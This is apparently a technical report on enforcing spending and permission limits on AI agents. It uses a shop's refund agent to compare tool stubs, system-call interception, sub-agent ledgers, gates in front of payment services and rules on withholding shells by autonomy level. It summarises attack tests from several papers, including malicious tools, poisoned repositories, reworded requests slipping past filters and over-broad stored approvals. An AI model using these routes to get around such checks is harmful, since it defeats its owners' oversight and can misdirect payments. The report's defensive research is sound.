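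If the program stops and the model runs it again from the start, the 80 dollars on B-2210 will pass the check a second time, because a total of 160 is within the limit. An idempotency key prevents this only if both runs use the same key. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) notes that a key named after the action or computed from its arguments stays the same when the code runs again, but a framework may issue a new call number each time. The shop should probably use the claim number, because two genuine claims could have the same order and amount.

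A malicious program can overwrite its copy of the stub, but it gains nothing, because the check and the credential are outside the container.

IBM's CUGA agent, described in *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents*, instead scans the code for calls to sensitive tools after the model writes a program. If it finds one, it pauses until a person approves, unless the owner has configured automatic approval. In a demonstration, a reworded request to delete data got past an earlier filter, but the scan stopped the resulting program before it could drop a database.

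A scan can stop a program before any payment goes out, while stubs can leave a batch half paid. But in the loop above, a scan would find one call to `refund` with no amount, so the person would have to approve the whole program without knowing what it will pay. A scan may also miss a tool name that the program assembles while it runs. The paper reports large gains in task success from CUGA's policies, but the five policies it describes in detail only guide the agent's work, so the gains are not evidence about the scan. The shop could use a scan as an early warning and rely on the stubs for enforcement.

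### Child processes

Stubs work only for programs written to use them. A coding agent also runs compilers, tests and package installers, which start child processes and use files and the network through system calls. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) intercepts these calls before the operating system's kernel carries them out.

A seccomp filter makes the kernel pass each relevant call to AgentBouncer as an access request. The request consists of an operation, a resource and, for files, whether the access is a read or a write. AgentBouncer compares it with earlier decisions from the same task and with 60 fixed rules, which allow common actions such as running system programs and reading shared libraries. If nothing matches, a language model judges whether the request is necessary and safe, based on the user's task, the tool call and the agent's stated reason for the call. The model can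 extend an approval to everything in a folder.

An average coding task without an attack led to 28,167 decisions:

| Source of the decision | Fixed rule or language model? | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The 60 rules | Fixed rule | 96.69% |
| A stored decision on the same request or its folder | Language model, reused automatically | 3.28% |
| A new judgement | Language model | 0.03%, or 7.8 per task |

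When AgentBouncer denies a request, the program receives a permission error and can keep running. In one test, a tool called `validate_patch` checked a code change as advertised, but also tried to delete a system file containing password data. AgentBouncer blocked only the deletion, and the agent finished its task.

Joos and Pradel combined 85 harmful goals with four ways to deliver an attack: an instruction in the task, a malicious tool, a planted script and a poisoned code repository. They paired each of the resulting 340 attacks with a real software bug for the agent to fix. The table compares AgentBouncer with three other defences. The last two columns come from 85 runs without an attack.

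| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Bugs fixed | Harmless tool calls that the defence made fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 71.5% | – |
| AgentSpec, fixed rules on the tool call | 28.8% | 63.5% | 25.9% |
| LlamaGuard-Tool, a model that judges the tool call | 11.5% | 1.2% | 71.6% |
| AgentSentinel, a model that judges events after they happen | 33.8% | 76.5% | 2.5% |
| AgentBouncer | 10.6% | 72.9% | 0.25% |
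| AgentBouncer with fixed rules only | 0% | 8.2% | 13.9% |

AgentSentinel also monitors running programs, but it reacts by killing the process, which was too late to prevent the full damage in 24 attacks.

The last row matters most for deterministic checks. AgentBouncer made almost 97% of its decisions with fixed rules, but when only those rules could grant approval, the agent couldn't write its changes to the project. The few decisions left to the model included the ones the work depended on. However, the same 60 rules applied to every task, and Joos and Pradel think fixed rules may be enough for work with a known pattern. The shop's sales analysis would probably qualify, because it reads one folder and writes to another.

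Most of the 36 successful attacks took steps that were not clearly harmful, such as reading a file that might be sensitive. The model also doesn't receive the content that a program writes to a file, which helps explain why 5 of 20 attempts to put malicious code in a shell's startup file succeeded. In two cases, a stored approval wrongly let the attacker's request through. In one, the model had approved a harmless read and extended the approval to a whole system folder, which also contained the attacker's target.

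AgentBouncer increased the average time per task from 60 to 108 seconds and added 0.36 cents in model costs. Without the fixed rules and stored decisions, the model would have taken about 25 hours and cost 13 dollars per task.

System calls are well suited to rules about files, but a call that contacts the payment service contains only an address and a port, and encryption usually hides the amount. Installing a package and sending stolen data to an attacker can look the same at this level. AgentBouncer therefore has a fixed rule that blocks every outgoing connection except those to its own proxy. The proxy decrypts web traffic and recovers each request's type, web address and content. A check there could find the 120 dollars in a refund request, but only if someone has programmed it with the payment company's refund format.

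### Sub-agents

Suppose the support agent refunds 300 dollars on an order and then hands the case to a sub-agent, which refunds another 300. If the sub-agent starts with its own ledger, both refunds pass. The harness therefore has to count every agent's refunds in one ledger. It also has to limit what a sub-agent may do:

allowed(sub-agent) = allowed(parent) ∩ requested(sub-agent)

If the harness applies this formula at every level, no chain of sub-agents can gain a permission that the first agent lacked. The ledger is still necessary because two agents can each stay within a limit while their combined total exceeds it.

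The check also needs to identify the agent behind each call. In Millstone and colleagues' system, the platform attaches this identity outside the arguments that the model controls. Otherwise, a sub-agent with narrow permissions could present itself as an agent with broader ones.

*AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) takes another approach to checking sub-agents. Its main agent never reads a tool's raw output, which may contain hidden instructions. For each tool call, the main agent first declares which fields to return, such as a name and an email address. A temporary worker agent then reads the output and returns only those fields. The worker can call more tools, and each of these calls starts another worker.

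Before a worker uses a tool that can change something, a validator decides whether the call fits the user's request. The validator sees the request, the proposed call and a list of earlier calls, but no tool outputs, so text planted in an output can't reach it directly. If it rejects the call, another model strips the tool output of anything that looks like an instruction, and the worker tries again, up to a limited number of times.

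The validator is a language model, so this is recursive mediation without a deterministic check. The main agent's calls also bypass the validator. For refunds, the shop would need a deterministic check that covers every agent, including the main one.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o mini, the full system reduced successful attacks from 30.7% to 0.8%, and agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. Most of the protection seems to come from keeping raw outputs away from the main agent. With that separation alone, 2.2% of attacks succeeded, compared with 8.6% when Wen and colleagues removed it but kept the validator and the cleaning step. The validator still helped agents complete ordinary tasks. When the system cleaned every output without consulting it, task success fell from 64.4% to 50.9%.

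The separation is also incomplete. The main agent accepts any valid JSON result, even if the fields differ from those it declared, and a text field can contain an attacker's words. Like a program in a sandbox, a worker could return a wrong amount that the refund check would allow.

### Checking where the effect lands

The shop can put the check in front of the payment service instead of following a program through all its calls. Every refund has to go through that service, whether it comes from a direct tool call, a loop, a child process or a sub-agent.

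Millstone and colleagues place such a boundary between agents and the services they use. A connector for each service translates its traffic into typed operations, such as "update this issue", along with the records and fields involved. The data's owner sets limits for all agents, and a separate policy for each agent can only tighten them. If the shop's owner policy allows 500 dollars per order, an agent's policy can lower the limit to 100 but can't raise it to 1,000. The boundary also filters replies, so it can remove a customer's address before the model receives an order.

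They tested a simplified version in 3,621 trials with four models and imitations of two business services, Jira and ServiceNow. A trial failed if protected data reached the agent or its answer, or if a forbidden change went through. In the main comparison, the failure rate fell from 57.6% to 0.2%. The share of requests that agents fulfilled also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%, partly because some requests asked for things the policy forbids. But the share fulfilled without breaking the rules or revealing protected facts rose by about 22 percentage points. The trials did not cover limits on totals, so they offer no direct evidence about a rule like the shop's.

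Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills*, address the problem that an agent can often cause the same effect in several ways. For example, it might have permission to pay an invoice through one tool, but make the payment with a shell command that no rule classifies as a payment. In their system, ClosureBound, an adapter at each protected service describes the effect in a fixed format. For a payment, the description could include the payer, the payee, the currency, the amount and the expected state of the ledger. A shell command and a tool call that make the same payment should then produce the same description and face the same limit. If the adapter can't interpret what general code will do, ClosureBound refuses the code or puts a conservative limit on its effects.

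ClosureBound also ties each approval to the exact versions of everything the agent's skill uses. It checks those versions again just before the effect, so if a helper package has changed since the approval, the agent needs a new approval. This may be hard to apply to existing skills. Zhu and Wang examined 549 public skills and found that only 21 of the 526 with bundled files named all of those files, and none formally declared its dependencies. Their prototype behaved as specified in 40 test cases, but they did not test it with a live model.

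Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, make sure that the service receives the request that the check approved. Only one component, the executor, can call services that have outside effects. A refund would go through four steps:

1. The agent proposes a refund of 120 dollars on order A-1043.
2. A trusted gateway adds the identity of the caller and the session, writes the complete request in a fixed form and computes a keyed fingerprint of it.
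3. The policy engine approves or refuses that fingerprint.
4. The executor recomputes the fingerprint from the request it is about to send. It sends the request only if the fingerprint matches, the approval is recent and nobody has used the approval before.

If the agent changes the amount to 1,200 dollars after the approval, the fingerprint no longer matches and the executor refuses the request. Ma and Schmid tried 25 ways to get around these steps, including forged, altered and reused approvals. The executor refused all of them and accepted all four legitimate requests.

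On AgentDojo, SecureClaw reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 31.5% to 0.6%, while success on ordinary tasks fell from 70.1% to 60.8%. The policy permitted all four attacks that still succeeded. In three of them, it allowed the kind of action, but the attacker had chosen the person affected. A policy check took about 15 milliseconds, or 149 with an optional design that splits the check between two servers for privacy.

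The table compares the places where the shop could check a refund of 120 dollars:

| Place of the check | What the check receives | Can it enforce the 500-dollar rule? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stub function | `refund("A-1043", 120)` | Yes | Refunds by any other route |
| System call | An address and a port | Only by blocking all refunds | The meaning of encrypted traffic |
| Decrypting proxy | A web request and its content | Yes, if it can interpret the payment company's format | Traffic that it can't decrypt |
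| In front of the payment service | A refund with its order and amount | Yes | Effects elsewhere, such as deleted files |

The shop therefore needs more than one check to protect more than refunds. A check in front of the payment service won't stop a program from deleting customers' photographs, but a rule about system calls easily can.

### What one unwrapped tool does to the guarantee

Developers often add a check by putting a wrapper around each tool, a few lines of code that check for permission before the tool acts. The guarantee then holds only if developers remember to wrap every tool. Khan used SoundGate, a gate that holds each action until it has permission, to study what happens when someone forgets a wrapper.

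Khan built SoundGate because the approval steps in popular agent frameworks were unreliable. For example, an agent might ask to refund 400 dollars, which needs a person's approval, and in the same step ask to email the customer that the money is on its way. In all five tested frameworks that can pause for approval before an action, the pause stopped only its own branch of the work, so the email could go out while the person was still deciding. In tests with live models, an action ran while another was awaiting approval in 215 of 1,200 runs without SoundGate and in none of 1,200 with it. The everyday rate is probably much lower, because on more natural customer-service tasks the models mostly made consequential calls one at a time.

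If the shop wraps `refund` but forgets a new tool called `send_voucher`, the vouchers go out without a check and without an error. The kernel can turn this silent leak into a refusal by blocking every route except the one to the gate. Khan tested several ways to do this:

| Enforcement | What happens to a tool without a wrapper | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Wrappers only | It acts without permission | Everything the tool can reach |
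| A network namespace that contains the gate | Its outside connections fail with "Network is unreachable" | Files, local sockets and shared memory |
| A network filter in the kernel (eBPF) | The kernel refuses connections to any address but the gate's | Files, local sockets and shared memory |
| A strict seccomp profile | The kernel refuses file writes, local sockets and shared memory | Any channel that the profile leaves out |

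The seccomp profile stopped a test tool from getting out through any of the three channels in the last row. Without the profile, the tool got out through all three. The profile also blocks legitimate file writes, but Landlock, another Linux feature, can allow them in a single folder.

With kernel enforcement, `send_voucher` would fail the first time the agent used it, so the shop would notice the missing wrapper before any vouchers disappeared.

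The gate itself adds little delay. In 20 simulated retail conversations, it added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each write and released all 20 legitimate writes. By comparison, AgentBouncer's language model took 3.3 seconds per decision. The wrappers also fail closed, so no refunds go out while the gate is down.

SoundGate would need changes to enforce the 500-dollar rule. For each action, it records the run, the idempotency key and whether approval is needed, but not an amount, so the shop would have to add the running total. A tool that can reach only the gate can't contact the payment service even after it gets permission, so a component outside the tool has to make the payment. SecureClaw's executor, for example, sends the request that the check approved, so a faulty tool can't get approval for 120 dollars and then pay 240. The shop still has to make sure that the executor pays only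 once.

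## Should general-purpose tools be withheld above a level of autonomy?

Once nobody approves an agent's individual actions, its owners should withhold any general-purpose tool whose worst effects would break the policy. In practice, the general-purpose tools that remain are mostly those that run in a sandbox. This recommendation is based on an argument rather than measurements. Searches of arXiv found no paper that explicitly states or tests such a rule, though they didn't cover the wider web. The argument also depends on the assumption that people understand the commands they approve.

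### Three scales of autonomy

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang define autonomy as how far an agent's design lets it operate without its user, and they grade it by the user's role. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) draw on their work at ExxonMobil to grade the autonomy a company allows an agent. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) proposes a scale for trading agents and doesn't claim it applies to other agents.

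| Level | The user's role (Feng and colleagues) | What people do (Zheng and colleagues) | What the agent may do (Shajari) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | Observe |
| 1 | Operator | Carry out the task, calling the agent for single steps | Recommend |
| 2 | Collaborator | Ask for advice, then act themselves | Act after approval |
| 3 | Consultant | Supervise the agent as it acts | Act within fixed bounds |
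| 4 | Approver | Set goals and constraints | Delegate |
| 5 | Observer | Set policies | – |

In the first of these scales, an operator plans the work and must approve the agent's suggestions before the agent carries them out. A collaborator shares the work with the agent and can take over the agent's part at any time. A consultant gives feedback while the agent plans and acts for long stretches. An approver steps in only when the stakes are high, and an observer only in extreme cases, for example to shut the agent down.

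The same level number can mean different things on different autonomy scales. If the support agent issues a refund that no employee has approved, it is a level 3 agent on Shajari's scale. On Zheng and colleagues' scale it is more likely level 4, because at level 3 an action without approval has to be reversible or come with some way to limit the harm. A rule such as "no shell above level 3" is therefore ambiguous. It is clearer to ask whether a person approves each call that could break the policy.

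### Autonomy is separate from capability and access

Zheng and colleagues also grade what an agent can do, from C1 to C5. This grade limits the autonomy a company can sensibly allow, so an agent at C3 can have level 3 at most. The company then checks whether the risk is acceptable at that level and, if not, moves down until it is. If the risk is too high even at level 1, the company has to redesign the agent. A very capable agent can therefore end up at a low level, with less autonomy than a less capable agent working on a narrow task.

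Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from what they call agency, which depends on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator, but runs all day without supervision, has high autonomy and low agency. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has low autonomy and high agency. They illustrate their levels of autonomy with a research agent that keeps the same tools, including code execution, while the user's involvement varies.

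So unlike the two frameworks, the exclusion rule limits an agent to fewer tools as its autonomy rises. It makes the agent's access to tools depend on how closely people supervise it.

### The exclusion rule

In its strict form, the rule is that an agent may not have general-purpose tools once people stop approving its individual actions. The argument has four steps:

1. As autonomy rises, people approve fewer individual actions.
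2. The deterministic check then has to stop bad calls that a person might have stopped before.
3. A check can't judge a call to a general-purpose tool, because the call doesn't show its effects.
4. The agent should therefore keep only tools whose calls the check can judge.

*ARC* (2026), a governance scheme for robots, has a rule of the same form. It defines levels from A0 (remote control by a person) to A5 (open autonomy) and caps the level for some kinds of action. A robot may give physical assistance only up to A2, with live supervision, and take part in clinical procedures only up to A1. ARC limits physical assistance because robots can't reliably judge the situation without a person, whereas the exclusion rule limits tools because the check can't evaluate the call.

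A test of the exclusion rule would have to vary both the agent's tools and how often a person approves its actions, and count policy violations. The comparison by Mak and colleagues varied only the tools and didn't count violations.

### Does the argument hold?

The first step follows from the definition of autonomy. Zheng and colleagues explain that at level 4 of their scale, correctness depends on the design, and failures come more often from a wrong specification than from a mistake in carrying it out. If the shop specifies the wrong refund limit, no employee will be there to notice.

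The second step holds for payments but not for everything an agent does. A company can also rely on being able to undo an action. Zheng and colleagues consider a coding agent's changes reversible if the agent saves them in version control, unlike commands that an agent sends to a chemical plant. For files, a trial run or a saved copy can provide much of the protection that an approval would.

The third step assumes that general-purpose tools are opaque, but `run_python` in the empty container isn't. Conversely, `send_reply` is narrow, but a fixed check can't evaluate what the agent promises in a reply. If nobody reads the replies any more, the argument applies to `send_reply` as much as to a shell.

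### Do people understand what they approve?

The rule also implies that a shell is acceptable at low levels of autonomy because a person approves each command, but approval helps only if the person can tell what the command will do. A person asked to approve `import job; job.run()` sees the same text the check receives, which doesn't show what `job.run()` does. They could open `job.py` and might understand a short script, but they would have to do so every time, and the agent could change the file after the approval.

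OpenClaw's *Policy as code* describes a way to deal with the changed file. OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal AI agents, ties each approval to the exact command, the folder it runs in, its environment and the contents of the files it names. If any of these changes, the command doesn't run. OpenClaw also refuses scripts and shell constructions when it can't establish these links. The employee can then be sure that the approved script is the one that runs, but still has to understand it.

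A better approach is to show people the effects. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of agents that run computer networks and cloud services, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) propose giving reviewers a package instead of the agent's conversation. The package contains the exact change, the conditions it depends on, the results of automatic checks, plans for trying the change on a small part of the system and for undoing it, and links to the evidence. They add that such a package doesn't guarantee a good decision. For a shell command, CAPER's effects report could serve the same purpose, although Wu and colleagues gave it to a language model, not to people.

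Experiments are needed to measure how well people do with or without such help. The test of SPIDES didn't measure this, because it assumed that the user recognises every unsafe request.

If the approver can't judge a command either, the level of autonomy makes no difference. A better rule therefore depends on who can judge the call:

```
if the check can judge every call to the tool: allow it at every level
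if a person can judge each call and approves it: allow it while that person is there
otherwise: withhold it at every level
```

The level of autonomy matters only in the second case, where a person can judge a tool's effects but a fixed check can't. An unconfined `run_python` with the payment credential usually falls under the last line, because even an employee who has read `job.py` can't know which amounts it will fetch while it runs.

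### Why many systems give the shell to their most trusted agents

Existing systems often seem to do the opposite of the exclusion rule. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, sorts agents into five tiers, and only the upper three get a shell:

| Tier | Intended work | Shell |
|---|---|---|
| `readonly` | Exploring and reviewing code | No |
| `scribe` | Writing in approved folders | No |
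| `operations` | Version control, testing and deployment | Yes |
| `specialist` | Coding and analysis | Yes |
| `orchestrator` | Coordinating other agents, with unrestricted tools | Yes |

A program checks an agent's tools against its tier during installation and rejects the agent if it requests more than the tier allows. Such limits seem to be rare. In Madatha's sample of 6,145 agent configuration files from public repositories, fewer than 1% declared any permissions, though Madatha warns that the program used to find these declarations is fragile.

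These tiers set an agent's privilege, meaning what it may access, whereas autonomy depends on how often a person decides. Madatha's system handles human decisions separately, stopping work for a person's review at four points: after the specification, after the design, before release and before the final merge. An `orchestrator` with a shell has high privilege but limited autonomy, because it still has to stop at all four. A `readonly` agent could have high autonomy despite its low privilege, since it could search files for hours unsupervised.

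The tiers therefore neither contradict nor satisfy the exclusion rule. An `orchestrator` can run many commands between reviews without anyone approving them. The main check on those commands is a deny-list of patterns taken from past attacks, such as downloading a script and running it immediately, and it has the weaknesses of any deny-list. Madatha confirmed that the controls catch violations planted for the test, but didn't measure how they affect developers' work.

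Some of the apparent conflict comes from different meanings of "autonomy". In *Herding CATs* (Agostino and D'Souza, 2026), a plain text file lists each agent's tools, and an agent with a short list counts as less autonomous than one with a long list that can also delegate work. *Agentao* (2026) likewise treats its permission modes, which range from read-only to full access, as rough levels of autonomy. If autonomy means the range of things an agent can do, a more autonomous agent has more tools by definition. Withholding general-purpose tools from more autonomous agents makes sense only if autonomy means acting without a person's decision.

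### Removing tools from the model's list

Owners can withhold a tool by leaving it off the list that the model receives, or by listing it and refusing every call. Agostino and D'Souza prefer leaving it off, because a model may ignore an instruction not to use a tool but can't call one that the harness doesn't offer.

In a read-only session, OpenClaw withholds the tools for editing and writing files. It leaves its shell tool, `exec`, in place but rejects every call to it. Full access, the widest mode, requires an administrator's permission.

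OpenClaw warns that its tool policy restricts tools by name, not by effect. If an owner forbids `write` but allows `exec`, the agent can still change files with shell commands. OpenClaw relies on the sandbox to limit those effects. The exclusion rule has the same problem if owners apply it by tool name, because they could overlook a tool like `run_tests`.

Withholding the shell can also leave most effects possible. In the coding session that *Reachability, Not Observation* analysed, removing only the shell would have eliminated one of the ten classes of effect, because other tools could still produce the rest. Withholding it still helps because the effects of a call to those tools are more likely to be clear from the call itself, so a check can assess them before the call runs.

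### Removing tools by task

Sidik and Rokach (2026), in *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, choose an agent's tools by its task. Their system, AgentWarden, runs on top of OpenClaw, which by default gives every session at least 15 tools. It works in three steps:

1. A small language model reads the user's first message and assigns the session to a type, such as summarising, web research or email. If it isn't confident, which happens in about 12% of sessions, the agent gets a cautious read-only set.
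2. AgentWarden tells the agent which tools it has and blocks the others in OpenClaw's settings. A summarising session gets 4 tools instead of 15, a reduction of 73%.
3. A second check examines each remaining call before it runs. It uses fixed rules first and a language model for some of the calls that pass them.

The system also learns from its records which tools each type of task needs, but it may never offer `exec` to customers with a trust level below 4 out of 5. This limit also depends on trust rather than supervision.

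In an automated test with 500 tasks, AgentWarden blocked all 70 calls to `exec`. One of its fixed rules always blocks this tool, so the result is weak evidence of how well it judges calls. Of the 100 malicious tasks, AgentWarden stopped 38, the model itself refused 54 and 8 got through. The language model in the last step also blocked about 22 harmless attempts to write files.

The results on AgentDojo, the benchmark with hidden instructions, are more informative:

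| | Without AgentWarden | With AgentWarden |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 90.3% | 88.9% |
| Attacks that succeeded, banking tasks only | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 90.7% | 89.7% |

Removing tools had almost no downside here, but it also prevented almost no attacks. Sidik and Rokach explain that these attacks work on the model's reasoning, which AgentWarden doesn't govern. An attacker who wants a payment can presumably use the same payment tool the legitimate task needs. The exclusion rule has the same limit. A manipulated support agent without `run_python` can still refund the wrong order through `refund`, so the shop needs the check on that tool at every autonomy level.

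### The network-operations ladder

The closest published match to the exclusion rule is the ladder of autonomy that Bilal and colleagues propose for network and cloud operations. Each rung specifies which tools the agent may use and what has to happen before it changes anything:

| Rung | Tools | Safeguards for changes |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Search, summaries and suggested queries | The agent can't make changes |
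| Analyst | The same, plus tools for diagnosing faults | The agent hands uncertain cases to a person |
| Planner-executor | Also drafts changes and applies them through a few approved tools | Automatic checks, a person's review and a plan for undoing the change |
| Closed-loop controller | Reads continuously and acts within a narrow set of permitted actions | Strict limits, automatic undoing, constant monitoring and regular audits |

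The agent gains power to act at higher levels of autonomy, but only through narrow tools. At the highest level, where it acts without waiting for anyone, Bilal and colleagues want the range of actions to be very limited. For the refund agent, that range would be `refund` with its 500-dollar limit.

Although the autonomy ladder supports withholding a shell at the top, it doesn't support granting one at the bottom, since the two lowest levels have no tools for making changes at all. Bilal and colleagues also advise against broad shell access as a default for any operational agent.

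They also suggest a graded version of the rule, in which an agent may carry out a change only if the risk is below a limit for its rung:

risk = α · reach + β · novelty + γ · (1 − coverage)

Reach is how much of the system the change could affect, and novelty is how far it differs from changes known to be safe. Coverage is the share of the change that the automatic checks examine, and α, β and γ are weights. They recommend reducing the agent's autonomy when coverage is low. For a call to `run_python` with the payment credential, a check on the refund amount examines nothing relevant, so coverage is zero and the last term is as large as it can be. The exclusion rule is the extreme case, in which zero coverage always means too much risk.

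Bilal and colleagues present the ladder as a design template and give no values for the weights. Their survey found fairly strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much less for agents that make changes. There is therefore little evidence about the top rungs, which matter most for the exclusion rule.

### Long coding tasks need a shell

The main objection to the strict rule is that it would prevent some of the most useful autonomous work. A coding agent that works for hours has to run tests, build programs and install software, and nobody can list all those commands in advance. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026), a company's report on its own agent, describes the shell as both the most useful tool and the most dangerous one, and considers it indispensable for realistic coding. Mak and colleagues also found that agents with only narrow tools did clearly worse.

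One answer is to keep the shell and check its commands more carefully. *Parallax* (2026) uses fixed rules to decide on file operations by path, but passes every shell command on to a second check, which fills in variables and aliases before looking for dangerous patterns. Like AgentTrust's rewriting of commands, this check can't reveal what a script will do while it runs, so it gives no guarantee for unattended work.

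A conditional exclusion is a better answer. Above the level where a person approves each command, the agent may keep a general-purpose tool under two conditions:

- The tool runs under an effect ceiling, and the policy permits everything below that ceiling.
- The environment contains no credentials, and the program can't use any from outside it.

The first condition applies the earlier definition of an effect-transparent tool to a sandbox. It makes the second logically unnecessary, because the ceiling already includes anything a program could do with a credential, but the second still helps if the owners have misjudged the ceiling. If someone opens the container's network by mistake, a program without a credential can leak whatever data it has, but the payment service should refuse its refund requests. In *Reachability, Not Observation*, missing credentials limited the shell in the same way.

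Suppose the shop wants an agent to rebuild its returns page overnight. The agent gets a shell in a container with a copy of the website's code, a test database of invented customers and the software packages it will need, which the harness has downloaded beforehand. It can run thousands of commands without approval. In the morning, the harness passes the new code to a developer, who decides whether to use it.

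The developer's review matters because the new code will later run outside the container, where the ceiling no longer applies. If the agent could also publish the page by itself, its effects would include anything the page can do on the live site, perhaps issuing refunds. Publishing should therefore be a separate, narrow tool that requires a person's approval.

The conditional rule is most limiting when the work requires access to live systems. An agent that repairs cloud services, like Microsoft's, can't do so in an empty container. Here the owners have to build narrow tools, hold back the agent's effects until they pass a check, or accept less autonomy.

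### When the level changes during the work

An agent's autonomy can rise without anyone changing its settings. For example, an employee might approve each shell command until six o'clock, then go home while the agent is still running. If the harness then runs commands without approval, the agent has unsupervised access to a shell.

By default, OpenClaw prevents this by refusing any command that needs approval when there is no way to ask anyone. An owner can change this behavior for most commands, but not for certain open-ended ones, such as code written directly into the command line. This is in effect an exclusion rule for individual commands, although it doesn't apply when the owner's policy requires no approval.

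An approval can also outlast the conditions it depended on. Shajari's system numbers each version of what an agent may do, and every approval includes the number that was current at the time. In one example, a trading agent gets permission for an order under version 41. While the order waits in a queue, new evidence leads the system to lower the agent's trading limit, which creates version 42. The system then refuses the order when its turn comes, because its approval has the old number. The shop could likewise create a new version when an employee leaves, so that a command approved just before six can't start at ten past.

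Shajari tested this with a simulated broker, and the system rejected outdated orders before they reached the broker. The test doesn't show that an outside payment service would reject them too. Shajari also describes how an agent might earn more authority through good results in a sandbox, but the agent never decides whether those results are good enough.

Owners who don't want to remove a tool can lower the agent's autonomy level instead. If a robot no longer meets the conditions of its permission, the ARC scheme automatically suspends the permission and lowers the robot's autonomy by one level.

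### The refund agent's tools at each level

The table applies these rules to the support agent, with a shop employee as the user. The 500-dollar check covers `refund` at every level. The customer still has to confirm each refund under Kovalenko and Redchych's rule for destructive tools. This confirmation doesn't count as supervision, because a customer has little reason to turn down money. The dollar amounts that require an employee's approval are examples.

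The shell in the fifth row works on the folder of customers' photographs and has no network access or credentials. An employee can judge its commands from a report of a trial run. Without an employee to do this, the agent keeps only the `clean-copies` script, because a fixed rule can judge that script's effects.

| Tool | Operator (1) | Collaborator (2) | Consultant (3) | Approver (4) | Observer (5) |
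|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `get_order`, `return_deadline`, `sales_summary` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `close_ticket`, `hand_over` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `refund` | Employee approves each | Employee approves each | Employee approves those above 50 dollars | Employee approves those above 200 dollars | The check decides alone |
| `send_reply` | Free text, if an employee approves it | Free text, if an employee approves it | Templates only | Templates only | Templates only |
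| Shell for the photographs, with a trial run | Employee approves each command | Employee approves each command | Only `clean-copies` | Only `clean-copies` | Only `clean-copies` |
| `run_python` in the empty container | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `run_python` with network access and the payment credential | No | No | No | No | No |
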